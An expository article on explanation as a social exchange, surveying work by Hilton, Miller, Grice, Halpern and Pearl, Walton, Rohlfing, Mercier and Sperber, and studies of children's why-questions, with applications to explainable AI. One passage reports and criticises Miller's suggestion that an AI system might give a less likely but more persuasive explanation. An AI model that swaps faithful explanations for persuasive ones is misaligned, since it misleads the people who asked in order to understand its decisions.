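# Explanation as Social Interaction

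## Who explains what to whom

An explanation is information that helps someone understand why something happened, or why a person or machine did what it did. Philosophers have long studied what makes an explanation good, mostly by looking at which causes it names and whether those causes produced the event. Social psychologists, and later some computer scientists, studied the exchange between the person asking and whoever answers. In their view, a good explanation depends partly on who is asking, what that person already knows and what puzzled them.

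In 1990, the social psychologist Denis Hilton observed that the verb "to explain" has three places to fill: "Someone explains something to someone." He noted that people speak of giving explanations but never of giving perceptions or memories. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey that drew on more than 250 social-science publications, quotes the passage to open its discussion of how people communicate explanations.

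The explainer gives the explanation, the explainee receives it, and the explanandum is the thing that needs explaining. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) illustrates these terms with a smart coffee machine that its owner controls with a phone app. If the app tells the owner why no coffee came out, the app is the explainer, the owner is the explainee and the machine's behaviour is the explanandum. The explainer and the thing explained can be separate systems, as they are here. A maintenance worker or a software developer could also ask about the machine, and an answer that helps one may not help another because their background knowledge differs.

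### Finding a cause and telling someone about it

A mechanic who finds a cracked hose has found a cause, but hasn't explained it to anyone until they tell the car's owner. Finding the cause is what psychologists call causal attribution, and Miller treats it as only one part of explaining, alongside the social process of passing the knowledge on.

Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, illustrates the two jobs with the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. The first job is diagnosis, which here means finding that cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket, a seal failed, and the rocket burned through. The second, which Hilton calls "tuning" the explanation, is choosing what to tell somebody based on their question. Someone asking about the shuttle's design should hear about the seals, and someone asking about the decision to launch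 that day should hear about the cold. Both answers come from the same causal story and are equally likely to be true.

Hilton's experiments suggest that people judge whether an explanation is true separately from whether it is useful. In one scenario, a watch breaks when a hammer hits it. The hammer seems the obvious explanation until people learn that the blow was part of a routine factory test, which makes a fault in the glass a better explanation. Participants who learned about the test rated the hammer explanation as less informative and less relevant, but they did not significantly lower their belief that the hammer broke the watch. In another scenario, a worker blames a factory for his lung cancer, and people then learn that he smokes heavily and has a family history of the disease. Here participants did lower their belief that the factory was the cause. The contrast between the two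 cases is hard to explain if a good explanation is simply a probable one, although ratings of short written stories are weak evidence of how people talk when something is at stake.

Philosophers have been slower to treat communicating an explanation as part of the subject. According to *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), they have tended to study conversational habits so that they can see past them, as astronomers do with atmospheric distortion. The paper argues instead that an account of explanation needs to clarify the communicative side first.

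When the explainer is a machine, it is easy to overlook the difference between finding the reasons for a decision and explaining them to someone. If an automated credit-scoring system rejects a loan application, an analyst may extract a list of the factors that lowered the score, and the applicant may read it and still not know whether the refusal was fair or what to change. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a framework for describing how AI explanations come about, separates an analyst's reading of the evidence from the account that reaches the recipient, who then interprets that account. Researchers have to check whether the recipient understands, because displaying the information does not ensure it.

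### The spider and the beetle

Miller invented a short dialogue to show what an explaining machine would have to do. In it, a program sorts pictures of arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) by a few visible features. In its simplified scheme, spiders have eight legs, eight eyes and no wings. Beetles, bees and flies have six legs. Beetles have two eyes, while bees and flies have five. Bees have four wings and flies have two.

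A person asks why a program labelled an image as a spider instead of a beetle. The program answers that the animal has eight legs, as spiders do, while beetles have six. When the person asks why it inferred eight legs instead of six, the program says it counted them and highlights all eight on the picture. The person then asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and it answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider". Finally, the person asks why it didn't choose octopus, since an octopus can have eight legs too. The program answers that its function is only to classify arthropods.

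The program is the explainer and the person is the explainee. At first the explanandum is the label "spider". The beetle is what philosophers call the foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind (the Q in "why P instead of Q?"). One exchange later, the explanandum is the leg count, which had just served as an answer. The reply about the training data also fits its question badly. The person asked whether spiders have eight legs, but the program replied with the converse, that eight-legged animals are mostly spiders, which leaves it open to the octopus objection.

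The dialogue, which Miller does not present as realistic, shows that such a program must keep a record of what it has already told the person and may have to work out what the person has concluded from it. The highlighted picture also shows that such an exchange need not be entirely in words.

The answer to a why-question depends on the foil. Leg count can explain why an image shows a spider rather than a beetle, but not why it shows a fly rather than a beetle, since flies and beetles both have six legs and differ in their eyes. Hilton holds that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". "Why did the United States drop the atom bomb on Japan?" may mean "rather than continue with conventional weapons" or "on Japan in 1945 rather than on North Korea in 1951". An answer to the second might mention the fear of nuclear retaliation, which was absent in 1945. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg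 (2017), in *Explainable AI*, give the example of Mr Jones, who opened a window "because he was hot". This does not explain why he didn't turn on the air conditioner instead, because heat is a reason to do either. Nor does it explain why Ms Smith, who sat closer, left the window to him.

The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that a contrastive question is generally easier to answer than a request for the complete cause, because only the difference between the two cases matters. The spider program, for example, can leave out eyes and wings. But people often don't state the foil. Other people are good at guessing it from wording and tone, while a program may have trouble getting it from the person asking at all.

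Miller reports that Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber think some why-questions have no foil and ask only about a plain fact. A curious person may want to know how something came about, step by step, without having expected anything else. On their account, people typically ask contrastive questions when an event surprises them. That seems a sensible limit on Hilton's claim, but it makes little difference here, since people who demand reasons for a decision have usually expected or hoped for a different one.

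### Explaining, justifying and persuading

Miller uses an example from Charles Antaki and Ivan Leudar to separate explanation from argument: "The water is hot because the central heating is on." If the speaker assumes that the hearer already accepts that the water is hot, the sentence explains why it is hot rather than cold. If the speaker thinks the hearer doubts it, the same sentence is an argument, and the speaker is using the heating as evidence to persuade the hearer that the water is hot.

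The wording of a remark doesn't show whether it explains a cause or backs a claim, and sometimes it does both. A listener, or a researcher with a transcript, has to work out what the speaker thought the hearer believed. This matters to anyone counting explanations in real talk. Antaki and Leudar (1992) analysed one conversation in *Explaining in conversation* and found that most of the apparent statements about causes were backing for claims.

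A justification gives reasons why a decision was right, whether or not those reasons led to it. Suppose a bank refuses a loan and tells the applicant that her income is too low. If low income led to the refusal, the bank has explained it. If something else led to the refusal, and a clerk later noticed that her income would also have been an acceptable reason, the bank has justified the refusal without explaining it. Hilton does not separate the two when discussing why the United States used the atom bomb instead of keeping to conventional weapons. The answer given is that the bombing saved hundreds of thousands of lives, which Hilton presents as the explanation that justified the decision. Whether this reason also moved the people who decided is a separate historical question.

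The explainee usually wants to understand, but the explainer may want to persuade them, whether to gain their agreement or trust or to end a complaint. Miller allows that an AI system might sometimes do better to give a less likely explanation that people find more convincing, if the aim is to get them to act in some positive way. This is a large concession, because it lets someone other than the explainee decide which actions are positive, and the explainee, who asked in order to understand the decision, can't tell that a more likely explanation was replaced.

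### Trust, reliance, faithfulness and plausibility

Four more words recur in research on explanations, and everyday speech tends to blur them.

Trust is an attitude towards an adviser. A driver trusts a mechanic if she believes the mechanic is competent and honest. Reliance is acting on the advice, for instance by paying for new brakes. A stranded driver may rely on the only garage for fifty miles without trusting it, so measuring one does not measure the other. Researchers call following wrong advice overreliance.

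Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what produced the decision, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to its audience. A friend who turns down dinner and says they have an early start has given a plausible explanation, but it is unfaithful if they declined because they dislike the restaurant.

An audience can immediately judge whether an explanation is plausible, but to judge whether it is faithful, they need independent evidence of how the decision was made, which they seldom have. When the spider program highlights eight legs, its explanation looks convincing, but a real image classifier might have based the same label on the web in the background. The risk of a plausible but unfaithful explanation is greatest with post-hoc explanations, which a person or system produces after the answer to account for it. These can be faithful, but nothing guarantees it.

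### How the social view came into AI

Computer scientists built programs that explained things interactively long before the current interest in explaining AI. *Generating Explanatory Discourse* (Cawsey, 1989), an Edinburgh doctoral thesis, presents a computer model of how to organise an explanation for a novice and manage the dialogue around it, including interruptions. In *Generating Interactive Explanations* (1991), Cawsey divided the work into planning what to say and planning the conversation.

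The resulting program, EDGE, explained electronic circuits. Sandra Carberry describes how it worked in a review of Cawsey's book *Explanation and Interaction*. Cawsey first collected transcripts of people explaining circuits, some with a listener who could respond and some without. The content was much the same in both, but the live exchanges also included moves such as checking whether the listener knew a concept before deciding how to explain it. Cawsey built these moves into the program. EDGE roughly estimated what users knew from their stated expertise, then revised the estimate as they answered or asked questions. It planned only a little ahead, so that an interruption or a sign of confusion could change what came next. When an explanation failed, the program could drop an assumption about what the user knew or try a different approach.

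Cawsey's system was also limited, because users worked through menus and had little power to steer the explanation. Cawsey tested it by having people obtain explanations of four circuits and fill in a questionnaire, mainly to find ways to improve it. Miller calls the evaluation anecdotal.

Johanna Moore and Cécile Paris took a similar approach at about the same time, in programs that give advice. Moore's system suggested improvements to code in the programming language Lisp. It recorded what each part of its explanation was meant to achieve and what it had assumed about the user, so it could interpret a vague follow-up question or recover when the user had misunderstood. In a review of Moore's *Participating in Explanatory Dialogues*, Cawsey praised the work but found a weakness that it shared with most research in the field, including Cawsey's own. Researchers assumed that human explanations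 were the right model for computers and that adapting an explanation to the user would make it more effective, but they had rarely tested either assumption on users.

Researchers later turned to machine learning, where systems learn patterns from data and even their builders struggle to explain how a given output arose. "Explainable AI" came to mean mostly techniques for simplifying such models. Miller suspects that researchers neglected interaction because of this change in technology. The older programs used explicit rules and goals, which suit dialogue, while the newer models first had to be made interpretable.

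Miller complained that researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He and his colleagues used the software designer Alan Cooper's phrase "inmates running the asylum" to describe experts building explanations that suited experts. They checked a reading list compiled by researchers for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Of the 17 papers on the topic, 11 cited no qualifying research on how people explain things, and one built its method on such research. Only four tested their explanations with data on human behaviour. Miller and his colleagues present this as an illustration, and the sample is tiny. They also note that Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, whose paper was among the 11, had learned what people need by running their own experiments with them.

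Their remedy is to start from how people explain things to each other, but Cawsey's old objection applies. Human habits of explanation may be a poor model for a machine, and only tests with users can show where they help.

The social view has since become common in AI research, at least as a starting point. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) adopts Miller and Hilton's idea that an explanation is a conversation and that the explainee decides when it is sufficient. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (2025) goes further and treats explanation as something explainer and explainee build together, which researchers call co-construction. The two parties work out during the conversation what needs explaining and when it has been understood. The paper describes a prototype that combines a language model with records of how a machine-learning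 system reached its results. Researchers still disagree on the basic terms. Zhong finds that some distinguish "interpretability" from "explainability" while others use them as synonyms, and Leue and colleagues compare four earlier definitions of an explanation before proposing another.

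## Theories of how explaining works and what it is for

Most theories of explanatory talk describe how the explainer picks an answer, how the answer affects the explainee's beliefs, and how the two know when to stop. They mostly assume the explainer wants to help. Theories about why people give each other reasons at all offer grounds to doubt that assumption.

### Choosing what to say

Hilton traced diagnosis, the first of his two stages, through *New York Times* reports on the Challenger disaster. The early explanations were little more than "something about the booster rocket", and the newspaper spent a long time narrowing this down. Each step made the explanation more useful but also easier to prove wrong. Cold weather was first suspected because ice might have blown onto the shuttle and punctured its skin. When that idea fell out of favour, so did cold weather as a cause, until it returned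 with the theory about the rubber seals.

Hilton also calls fitting the answer to the question "presentation". It is a separate problem because any event has far too many causes to list. A train might not have crashed if it had been slower or lighter, or if a rail had not been bent. People name the bent rail because trains normally run at that speed with that load. The wording of the question can also change the answer. People tend to explain a roommate's choice of chemistry by talking about the roommate, and their own choice by talking about chemistry. Hilton reports that Ann McGill greatly reduced this difference by asking "why did you in particular choose chemistry?"

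Hilton argues that a well-presented explanation follows the rules of ordinary conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice set out in 1975. Grice assumed that people who talk to each other usually cooperate, so each says what the conversation needs at that point. He grouped the rules under four maxims: quality, quantity, relation and manner.

The maxim of quality is to say only what you believe and have evidence for. If a speaker explains the explosion by saying that the morning was cold, the unspoken steps between the cold and the explosion must be true as well. A speaker who used the same words but had the punctured skin in mind would be giving a false explanation. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. If the listener already knows that the cold played a part, they learn nothing from the answer, and the speaker should go on to the seals.

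The maxim of relation is to be relevant. Listeners can't see what the weather has to do with an explosion unless they know that the boosters had rubber seals and that rubber stiffens in the cold. The maxim of manner is to be clear, so the speaker should say "rubber seals" to anyone who has never heard of an O-ring.

The maxims can conflict. If Mary plays the violin well, "she is musical" is a safer explanation than "she is talented", but listeners can infer less from it about how she will do at anything else. Speakers also break the maxims on purpose and expect listeners to notice. In Miller's example, someone is asked about the food at an event and replies that it was certainly healthy, implying that it did not taste good. In some experiments, people adjust an explanation to a listener's knowledge, and in others, irrelevant detail weakens a listener's conclusions. These results suggest that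 people expect conversation to follow the maxims.

Under Grice's maxims, speakers should give listeners the information they need, but the maxims don't specify how to work out what that is. They also describe cooperative talk, and a clerk who mainly wants a complainant to go away may follow them only as far as it suits the clerk.

### Ruling out possibilities

In *Causes and Explanations* (2008), the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl give a precise definition of explanation that depends on what the person asking already knows. They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which a Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who already knows about his job needs to hear that asbestos fibres cause cancer, while someone who already knows what asbestos does needs to hear about his job.

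Halpern and Pearl define an explanation as, roughly, a fact that the explainee doesn't know for certain and that, if true, would be a cause of the event whatever else turns out to be true. A cause is usually something without which the event would not have happened. Halpern and Pearl loosen this test to handle cases like that of two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest, when either match alone would have burned it down. Each match still counts as a cause, because it would have made the difference if the other arsonist had not dropped one.

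An example from *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* shows how the definition works. Bob comes home and finds that someone has drunk his milk. He knows it was Charlie or Dana or both, and that either could have drunk that much alone. He asks a third roommate, Alice, why his milk is gone.

| What Bob considers possible | If Alice says "Charlie drank it" | If Alice says "Charlie and Dana drank it" |
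|---|---|---|
| Only Charlie drank it | Still possible | Ruled out |
| Only Dana drank it | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Both drank it | Still possible | Still possible |

Halpern and Pearl set four conditions for an explanation, and "Charlie drank it" meets them all. Bob is sure that the milk is gone. Charlie's drinking is a cause in every situation Bob still considers possible in which Charlie drank. The answer has no unnecessary parts, and Bob didn't already know it. "Charlie and Dana drank it" fails because naming Charlie alone would have been enough.

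This is an odd result if both of them did it and Bob wants to ask the culprits to stop. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* uses the case to argue that brevity should not be part of the definition. It makes a similar objection to the requirement that an explanation be news. Suppose a house with a thatched roof burns down after a drought, and Bob knows about the roof and the drought but not which of them mattered. "Because the roof was thatched" is a good explanation even though Bob already knew the roof was thatched, because it tells him that the roof was a cause.

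Halpern has since revised the definition. In the version that *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) uses, an explanation must be enough to bring about the event in every situation the asker considers possible. For example, either lightning or a dropped match explains a forest fire if the asker is sure that one would have been enough. If the asker isn't sure, only the two together explain it.

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* requires only that the event happened and that the explanation names a cause of it. Listeners infer the rest by thinking about why the speaker chose those words. In the milk case, suppose Bob starts by thinking the three situations equally likely. If he takes "Charlie drank it" literally, he rules out the situation where only Dana drank it and gives the other two a probability of one half each.

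But Bob can consider what Alice would have said if both had done it. Suppose she chooses each true answer in proportion to the probability that a literal listener would assign to the real situation after hearing it. If only Charlie drank the milk, her only true answer is "Charlie". If both did, she could name Charlie, Dana or both, and the listener would assign the real situation a probability of 1/2, 1/2 or 1, respectively. She would then name only Charlie a quarter of the time. So when Bob hears "Charlie", he should think it four times as likely that Charlie acted alone as that both drank the milk, which gives probabilities of 80% and 20%.

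Listeners therefore learn from what an explainer leaves out, so an explainer can mislead them by omission. If Alice is protecting Dana, she can say something true and still leave Bob 80% sure of something false. Checking the truth of each statement in an explanation would not detect this.

*Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (2020) makes a different objection, that Halpern and Pearl do not discuss how the explainer's beliefs may differ from the explainee's, or whether the explainer's beliefs are adequate. Alice has to guess which possibilities Bob has in mind. If he also suspects that the carton leaks and she doesn't realize it, her answer may not suit him. Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) extends the definition to questions with a foil, but the explainer still has to know what the asker has in mind. In practice people find this out by talking, which a definition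 of a single good answer does not cover.

### From the first question to the examination

The philosopher Douglas Walton treated explaining as a kind of game with permitted moves. *A dialogue system specification for explanation* (Walton, 2011) divides the game into an opening stage, an explanation stage (which Miller calls exploration) and a closing stage. An explanation succeeds if the explainer transfers understanding to the explainee. *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue* (Bex and Walton, 2011) lists the moves in detail, and the Challenger disaster can again illustrate them.

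The explainee opens by asking why the shuttle exploded. The rules allow this question only if both people accept that the shuttle exploded and the explainee doesn't already have an explanation. The explainer must then either explain or admit that they can't. The explainer might answer that cold made the seals brittle, flames leaked out, and the fire reached the main fuel tank. The explainee must then say whether they understand.

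When people don't understand a story, it is often because part of it doesn't fit how they expect such things to go. The explainer's job is to find the missing fact. Bex and Walton describe a man who walks into a restaurant, orders a hamburger, then takes off his trousers and offers them to the waiter. The story makes no sense until we learn that the waiter had spilled hot soup on the man's legs.

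In the closing stage, the explainee says that they understand, but they may be mistaken or just being polite. Walton proposes that the explainer test this with an examination. He draws on the philosopher Michael Scriven's point that people show understanding by answering new questions about what they have heard, not by repeating it. For example, the explainer might ask whether Challenger would have been in the same danger on a warm day, which someone who has only memorised the words "brittle seals" may not know.

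Bex and Walton also use examination to test the explainer, with the explainee asking questions and looking for inconsistencies in the story. This can reveal that the story is false, which examining the explainee's understanding may not. If a system only quizzes its users, they could come to understand its explanation very well without finding out that it is wrong.

None of this guarantees that the dialogue will end, since anyone can answer an explanation with another "why?". Miller calls the result a failure cycle, in which the explainee keeps asking for further explanations. Walton lets the parties close the dialogue for "practical reasons", such as running out of time. Bex and Walton also forbid making exactly the same move twice, though a questioner could get around that by rewording. Abdallah Arioua and Madalina Croitoru later added a running list of what the explainee has yet to understand.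 In *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*, Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra (2025) describe the explanation as successful when the list is empty.

The practical stopping rule is sensible, but it ends the conversation without showing that anyone has understood. It also matters who gets to use it, because a company that closes a complaint for practical reasons is in a very different position from a tired parent.

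### How a challenge turns explanation into argument

Under Bex and Walton's rules, people may explain only what both sides accept, and argue only for what the other side does not yet accept. So when the explainee challenges a claim, the explainer has to argue for it rather than explain it. Suppose the explainee interrupts the Challenger story to ask how anyone knows that the seals were brittle. Explaining how brittle seals leak won't help, because the explainee has not accepted that they were brittle. The explainer needs evidence, such as the engineers' testimony. If the explainee accepts it, the brittle seals become common ground, and the explainee can go back to asking why they let the flames through.

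Bex and Walton use an example to show why it matters to keep track of these shifts. Allen says that the city council should protect some old warehouses because they are architecturally valuable. When Beth asks why they are valuable, he says that old buildings give the town its distinctive character. She agrees, and asks why old buildings give the town its character. He answers that they are architecturally valuable.

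Allen's explanation is circular. This would be a fallacy if he were still trying to prove that the buildings give the town its character. But Beth already accepts that, and he is only helping her understand it, so Bex and Walton consider the circularity harmless. The explanation still doesn't seem to tell her much. Their medical example is more persuasive, because an explanation of a circular process has to be circular. Weight gain raises a diabetic's insulin, the insulin increases appetite, and eating more adds weight.

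Beth's question about value was ambiguous, because people can ask "why?" to understand or to disagree politely. Bex and Walton suggest asking the questioner which they meant. Shaheen and colleagues build this distinction into a dialogue system for medical experts, with separate requests for explaining, justifying and clarifying a term. In their invented example, a general practitioner asks a psychologist to justify a diagnosis of depression, and an endocrinologist proposes an underactive thyroid instead. Later the endocrinologist asks why the psychologist wants a particular hormone test.

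Separate requests make the record of a discussion easier to interpret, but they are less tactful. A junior doctor may prefer to ask "why?" because they can do so without openly disagreeing.

Walton's rules are a proposal for orderly dialogue, and real conversations need not follow them. Prashan Madumal and colleagues instead derived their own set of moves from recorded dialogues. In Walton's model, both parties know from the start what needs explaining, which seems especially doubtful as a description of everyday talk.

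### The explanandum as a moving target

Katharina Rohlfing, who studies how people learn through interaction, and her colleagues reject that starting point. In their account of co-construction, the explanandum (the thing being explained) is a "moving target" that can change during the conversation. The participants also decide together what kind of understanding is enough, which may be a full grasp of a mechanism or just knowing what to do next.

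Two activities, monitoring and scaffolding, keep the process going. In monitoring, the partners watch each other for signs such as nods, hesitations and questions. The term scaffolding comes from research on how adults help children with tasks slightly beyond them. The adult simplifies the task or points out what the child has missed, and withdraws the help as the child improves. Rohlfing and her colleagues extend the idea to explanations and say that the explainer and explainee scaffold each other. For instance, the explainer can tell from the explainee's half-right summary what to try next.

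Their main example is a person looking for a new job. An algorithm compares her with similar clients and recommends an unusual combination of further training. A system that tailors explanations to a user profile might record her education and computer knowledge before the conversation starts, then choose a simple explanation of how the algorithm reached its recommendation.

That account could suit her perfectly and still answer the wrong question. She may want the reasons so that she can dispute the recommendation, or she may want to know whether to accept it and what to do next. If the training is in health services and she knows little about the field, she may not have a clear question until she has heard more. Her first questions then lead to others she could not have asked at the start, so a profile made beforehand cannot include them.

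The framework also has a formal version. Let C(t) be the explainee's understanding at time t. The explainer can't observe it, so they build a model of it, M(t), from the signals they see. They compare M(t) with G(t), what they want the explainee to understand, and use the difference to decide what to say. In Rohlfing's framework, M changes as the explainee reacts and G can change too, whereas with a fixed profile M stays as it was at the start.

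In *Social Explainable AI*, a report on a research meeting, Främling, Lim and Rohlfing (2023) similarly criticize systems that sort users into groups by their beliefs and assumptions. Such a system suits a typical member of the group but can't adjust during the conversation. This contrast can be overdrawn, because a profile is a reasonable first guess, and Cawsey's program EDGE was already revising its guesses about users around 1990. The framework adds the claim that the question changes along with the explainer's picture of the listener.

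Rohlfing and her colleagues also place each conversation inside a wider social practice. For example, a job adviser and a client arrive with expectations about who asks, who answers and who decides that the matter is closed. People who explain things also tend to follow a familiar sequence, in which they establish that a topic is relevant, settle what needs explaining, set out the relations, close the explanation and move on. This sequence looks much like Walton's stages, except that it includes settling what needs explaining.

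They had little evidence for this when they proposed it. They drew on studies of children and of other joint tasks, and acknowledged that they lacked findings on how scaffolding works in explanatory conversations. Failure is also harder to spot when the goal of an explanation can change during the conversation. An adviser who can't say why the algorithm chose those courses might turn the conversation to how to enrol. The client may leave satisfied, and seem to understand what the adviser now wants her to understand, even though nobody answered her original question.

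### Reasons for convincing others and justifying oneself

The adviser who changes the subject is protecting the recommendation, and perhaps their own standing. This may be ordinary. According to the report by Främling and colleagues, Kary Främling said in a talk at the same meeting that people often explain themselves to convince others that their reasoning was rational.

In the paper *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) and the book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose a general theory that reasoning evolved for use on other people. They think this explains why people mostly look for support for what they already believe, and accept weak reasons for it. Those habits would be strange if people reasoned mainly to find the truth for themselves.

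Their argument begins with the risks of communication. Listeners gain a great deal from what others tell them, but others may be mistaken or lying, so listeners consider who is speaking and whether the message fits what they already know. This vigilance protects them but also makes them reject true information from people they have no special cause to trust. A speaker can overcome this distrust by giving reasons, which the listener can judge without trusting the speaker.

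On this view, people argue for their own side because a speaker needs reasons that will work on the listener and can leave the listener to find the faults. The theory predicts that people will be lazy and one-sided when they produce reasons and more demanding when they judge someone else's. In the 2017 book, Mercier and Sperber give equal weight to a second use, justifying oneself. They argue that people usually decide by intuition and find reasons afterwards to show that they acted sensibly.

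They rely partly on a study of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) found that 9% of students working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six who discussed it. If each group had adopted the answer of any member who could solve it alone, about 40% of the groups should have succeeded, so discussion did more than spread answers that someone already had. But the result shows only that exchanging reasons can help people think, which could also be true if reasoning evolved for some other purpose.

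There is also some evidence that people are more vigilant towards speakers with an obvious interest in being believed. Miller describes an experiment by Dodd and Bradshaw in which people read an account of a car accident from either a neutral bystander or the driver. People later recalled the account's false implications as facts if they came from the bystander, even when they had first observed the correct facts, but not if they came from the driver. If users see a machine as a neutral bystander, they may accept its explanations with as little vigilance.

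### Reasons as commitments

The philosophers Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki start from a different problem, how people predict one another. McGeer set out her view in *The Regulative Dimension of Folk Psychology* (2007), and Zawidzki developed a related one in the book *Mindshaping* (2013). Both argue that people also make themselves easier to predict, partly by giving reasons and then trying to live up to them. In their view, this is why guessing each other's beliefs and desires, the usual account of how people predict one another, works as well as it does. Guessing alone should work badly, because many combinations of beliefs and desires could lie behind the same action.

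Suppose someone turns down a job and says she doesn't want to leave her city. If she takes a job in another city a month later, her friends can fairly ask what happened. She knows this, so she has some reason to stay, or at least to have an explanation ready. Her friends can now better predict what she will do, because she has given them a standard to hold her to.

Perhaps she really turned the job down because she disliked the manager, and then settled on a more respectable reason. Her explanation was unfaithful, but it may still become a good guide to what she does next, because she now acts on it. An explanation can therefore get different results when checked against the past and against future behaviour.

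Walton's dialogues also involve commitment. Under Bex and Walton's rules, a player becomes committed to any claim, argument or explanation they put forward. They may withdraw it, but they can't take on commitments that contradict each other. These rules cover only what the players say to each other, but McGeer and Zawidzki extend the idea of commitment to what people do afterwards.

Small choices of wording suggest that speakers pay attention to what they commit themselves to. Miller reports work by Bertram Malle and colleagues on sentences such as "She went back in because the key is in the house". This wording suggests that the speaker also believes the key is there. A speaker who says "because she thinks the key is in the house" avoids endorsing the belief. This fits the commitment view, but a speaker who only wanted to make a good impression might choose the same words.

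Mercier and Sperber also agree with McGeer and Zawidzki that people who justify themselves let others know what to expect of them. Their theories of purpose differ more in emphasis than in substance. Mercier and Sperber think a reason has served its main purpose once the listener accepts the claim or thinks well of the speaker, while McGeer and Zawidzki think much of its purpose is served later, when the speaker has to act.

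### Objections and replies

An obvious objection to both theories is that people benefit from explaining things to themselves, when they have nobody to persuade and make no promise about their future behaviour. Michelene Chi and colleagues (1994) asked school students to explain a text on blood circulation to themselves as they read it, and these students learned more than others who read it twice. Miller cites further work by Bob Rehder and Tania Lombrozo showing that explaining helps people learn and generalise.

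A defender of the social theory can reply that explaining may have evolved for use with other people and still help those who explain things to themselves. People can argue with an imagined critic, and students in self-explanation studies often speak aloud to a researcher anyway. The reply is reasonable, but one could call almost any private benefit a by-product of a social skill. It would be more convincing if self-explanation worked better for people who expected someone to challenge them.

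Another objection is that much explanation begins with someone who wants to know something. A cyclist who asks why her chain keeps slipping is not judging the mechanic's character, and the mechanic has little to defend. Mercier and Sperber can leave this case to other theories because theirs is mainly about reasons for opinions and actions, but that limits what it covers. It fits a bank defending its refusal of a loan better than an engineer explaining why a seal failed. One kind of explanation can also turn into the other. For example, an engineer who approved the seal may start defending that decision.

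Critics can also accept that people reason one-sidedly without accepting the evolutionary explanation. People may look for support for their beliefs because it takes less effort or because being wrong is unpleasant. Mercier and Sperber reply that their theory also predicts the difference between how people produce reasons and how they judge other people's. This difference is stronger evidence for the theory than bias alone, but it does not prove what reasoning evolved to do.

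People often give a reason and then ignore it, which is a problem for the commitment view. McGeer and Zawidzki can accept some inconsistency, as long as criticism and embarrassment make reasons a better guide to later behaviour than they would otherwise be. That depends on somebody remembering what the speaker said and being able to object. It may fail for a large organisation, where one employee writes the explanation and another makes the next decision. It may also fail for a program that generates explanations separately from its decisions, because nothing then makes its later decisions match its explanations.

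### Where the theories make different predictions

Much of what people do when they explain is compatible with all these theories. For instance, an explainer might give a longer explanation after a refusal because the explainee lacked information or because the explainer felt under attack. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could vary how much the explainee knows separately from whether they agree. On Hilton's and Halpern and Pearl's accounts, explainers should supply what the explainee doesn't know. On Mercier and Sperber's account, they should put more effort into explaining to a well-informed explainee who disagrees than to an uninformed one who agrees.

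The theories also predict that conversations will end for different reasons. In Walton's account, the explainee should stop once they understand, and should then be able to answer new questions. If the explainer's aim is to persuade, the conversation may stop when the explainee gives in, whether or not they could answer such questions. Rohlfing's framework predicts that the question at the end will often differ from the one at the start. Recordings can show changes in the question and signs of acceptance, but showing that someone understood requires a test afterwards, because people say "okay" for many reasons.

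An experiment could test another of the framework's predictions. One explainer would have an accurate profile of the explainee but no way to see or hear them react, while another would watch and listen without a profile. If the profile accounts for most of an explainer's success, the first should do about as well as the second. If monitoring matters as Rohlfing and her colleagues say, the second should increasingly outperform the first as the conversation goes on, particularly when the explainee starts without a clear question.

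Testing the commitment view requires evidence from later behaviour. If the view is right, people who state a reason should act on it more consistently than people with the same motive who kept it to themselves, and the difference should grow when someone who heard the reason is watching. Listeners should also predict the speaker's behaviour in new cases more accurately after hearing the reason. If they only become more confident in their predictions, or more willing to accept the decision, the explanation has persuaded them without making the speaker easier to predict.

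## How people ask for explanations in recorded conversations

Children begin to ask "how" and "why" at around two and a half, and psychologists have disagreed about what they want when they ask. James Sully and Jean Piaget thought that young children assume everything has a purpose, so a child who asks why the wind blows wants to know what the wind is for. ASCD's *What Children Learn from Questioning* (2015), an article for teachers, notes that both men relied on diaries kept by parents or teachers. Parents sometimes suspect that the child only wants attention.

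Researchers can use recordings to test whether children want attention or an explanation, because recordings show what a child does after getting an answer. A child who wants an explanation should keep trying until they get one, instead of being content with any friendly reply.

### What children do with the answer

Brandy Frazier, Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman (2009) tried this test first on recordings and then in a laboratory. The recordings were of six children aged 2 to 4 talking at home with parents, siblings and visitors. In more than 580 transcripts, the children asked over 3,100 "how" and "why" questions, such as "How can snakes hear if they don't have ears?" According to Live Science, they got an explanation about 37% of the time. They were more than four times as likely to ask a follow-up question after an explanation as after another kind of reply. After a reply without an explanation,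 they were more than twice as likely to ask the same question again.

At home, parents may give better answers to children who are already interested, which would produce the same pattern. In the laboratory, the researchers controlled the answers. They showed 42 children aged 3 to 5 puzzling things, such as a box in which every crayon was red and a story about a boy who poured orange juice on his cereal. When a child asked why the boy did that, the adult gave one of two prepared replies. One explained his action ("He thought it was milk in the pitcher"), and the other was only on the same subject ("I like to put milk on my cereal").

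Children agreed, nodded or said "oh" after nearly 30% of explanations and just under 13% of other replies. They repeated the question after only 1% of explanations but more than 20% of other replies. Both kinds of reply came from an attentive adult who stayed on the subject, so a wish for attention can't easily account for the difference. The children could evidently recognise an explanation, but they may not have understood it, and they had no way to check that the boy had mistaken the juice for milk.

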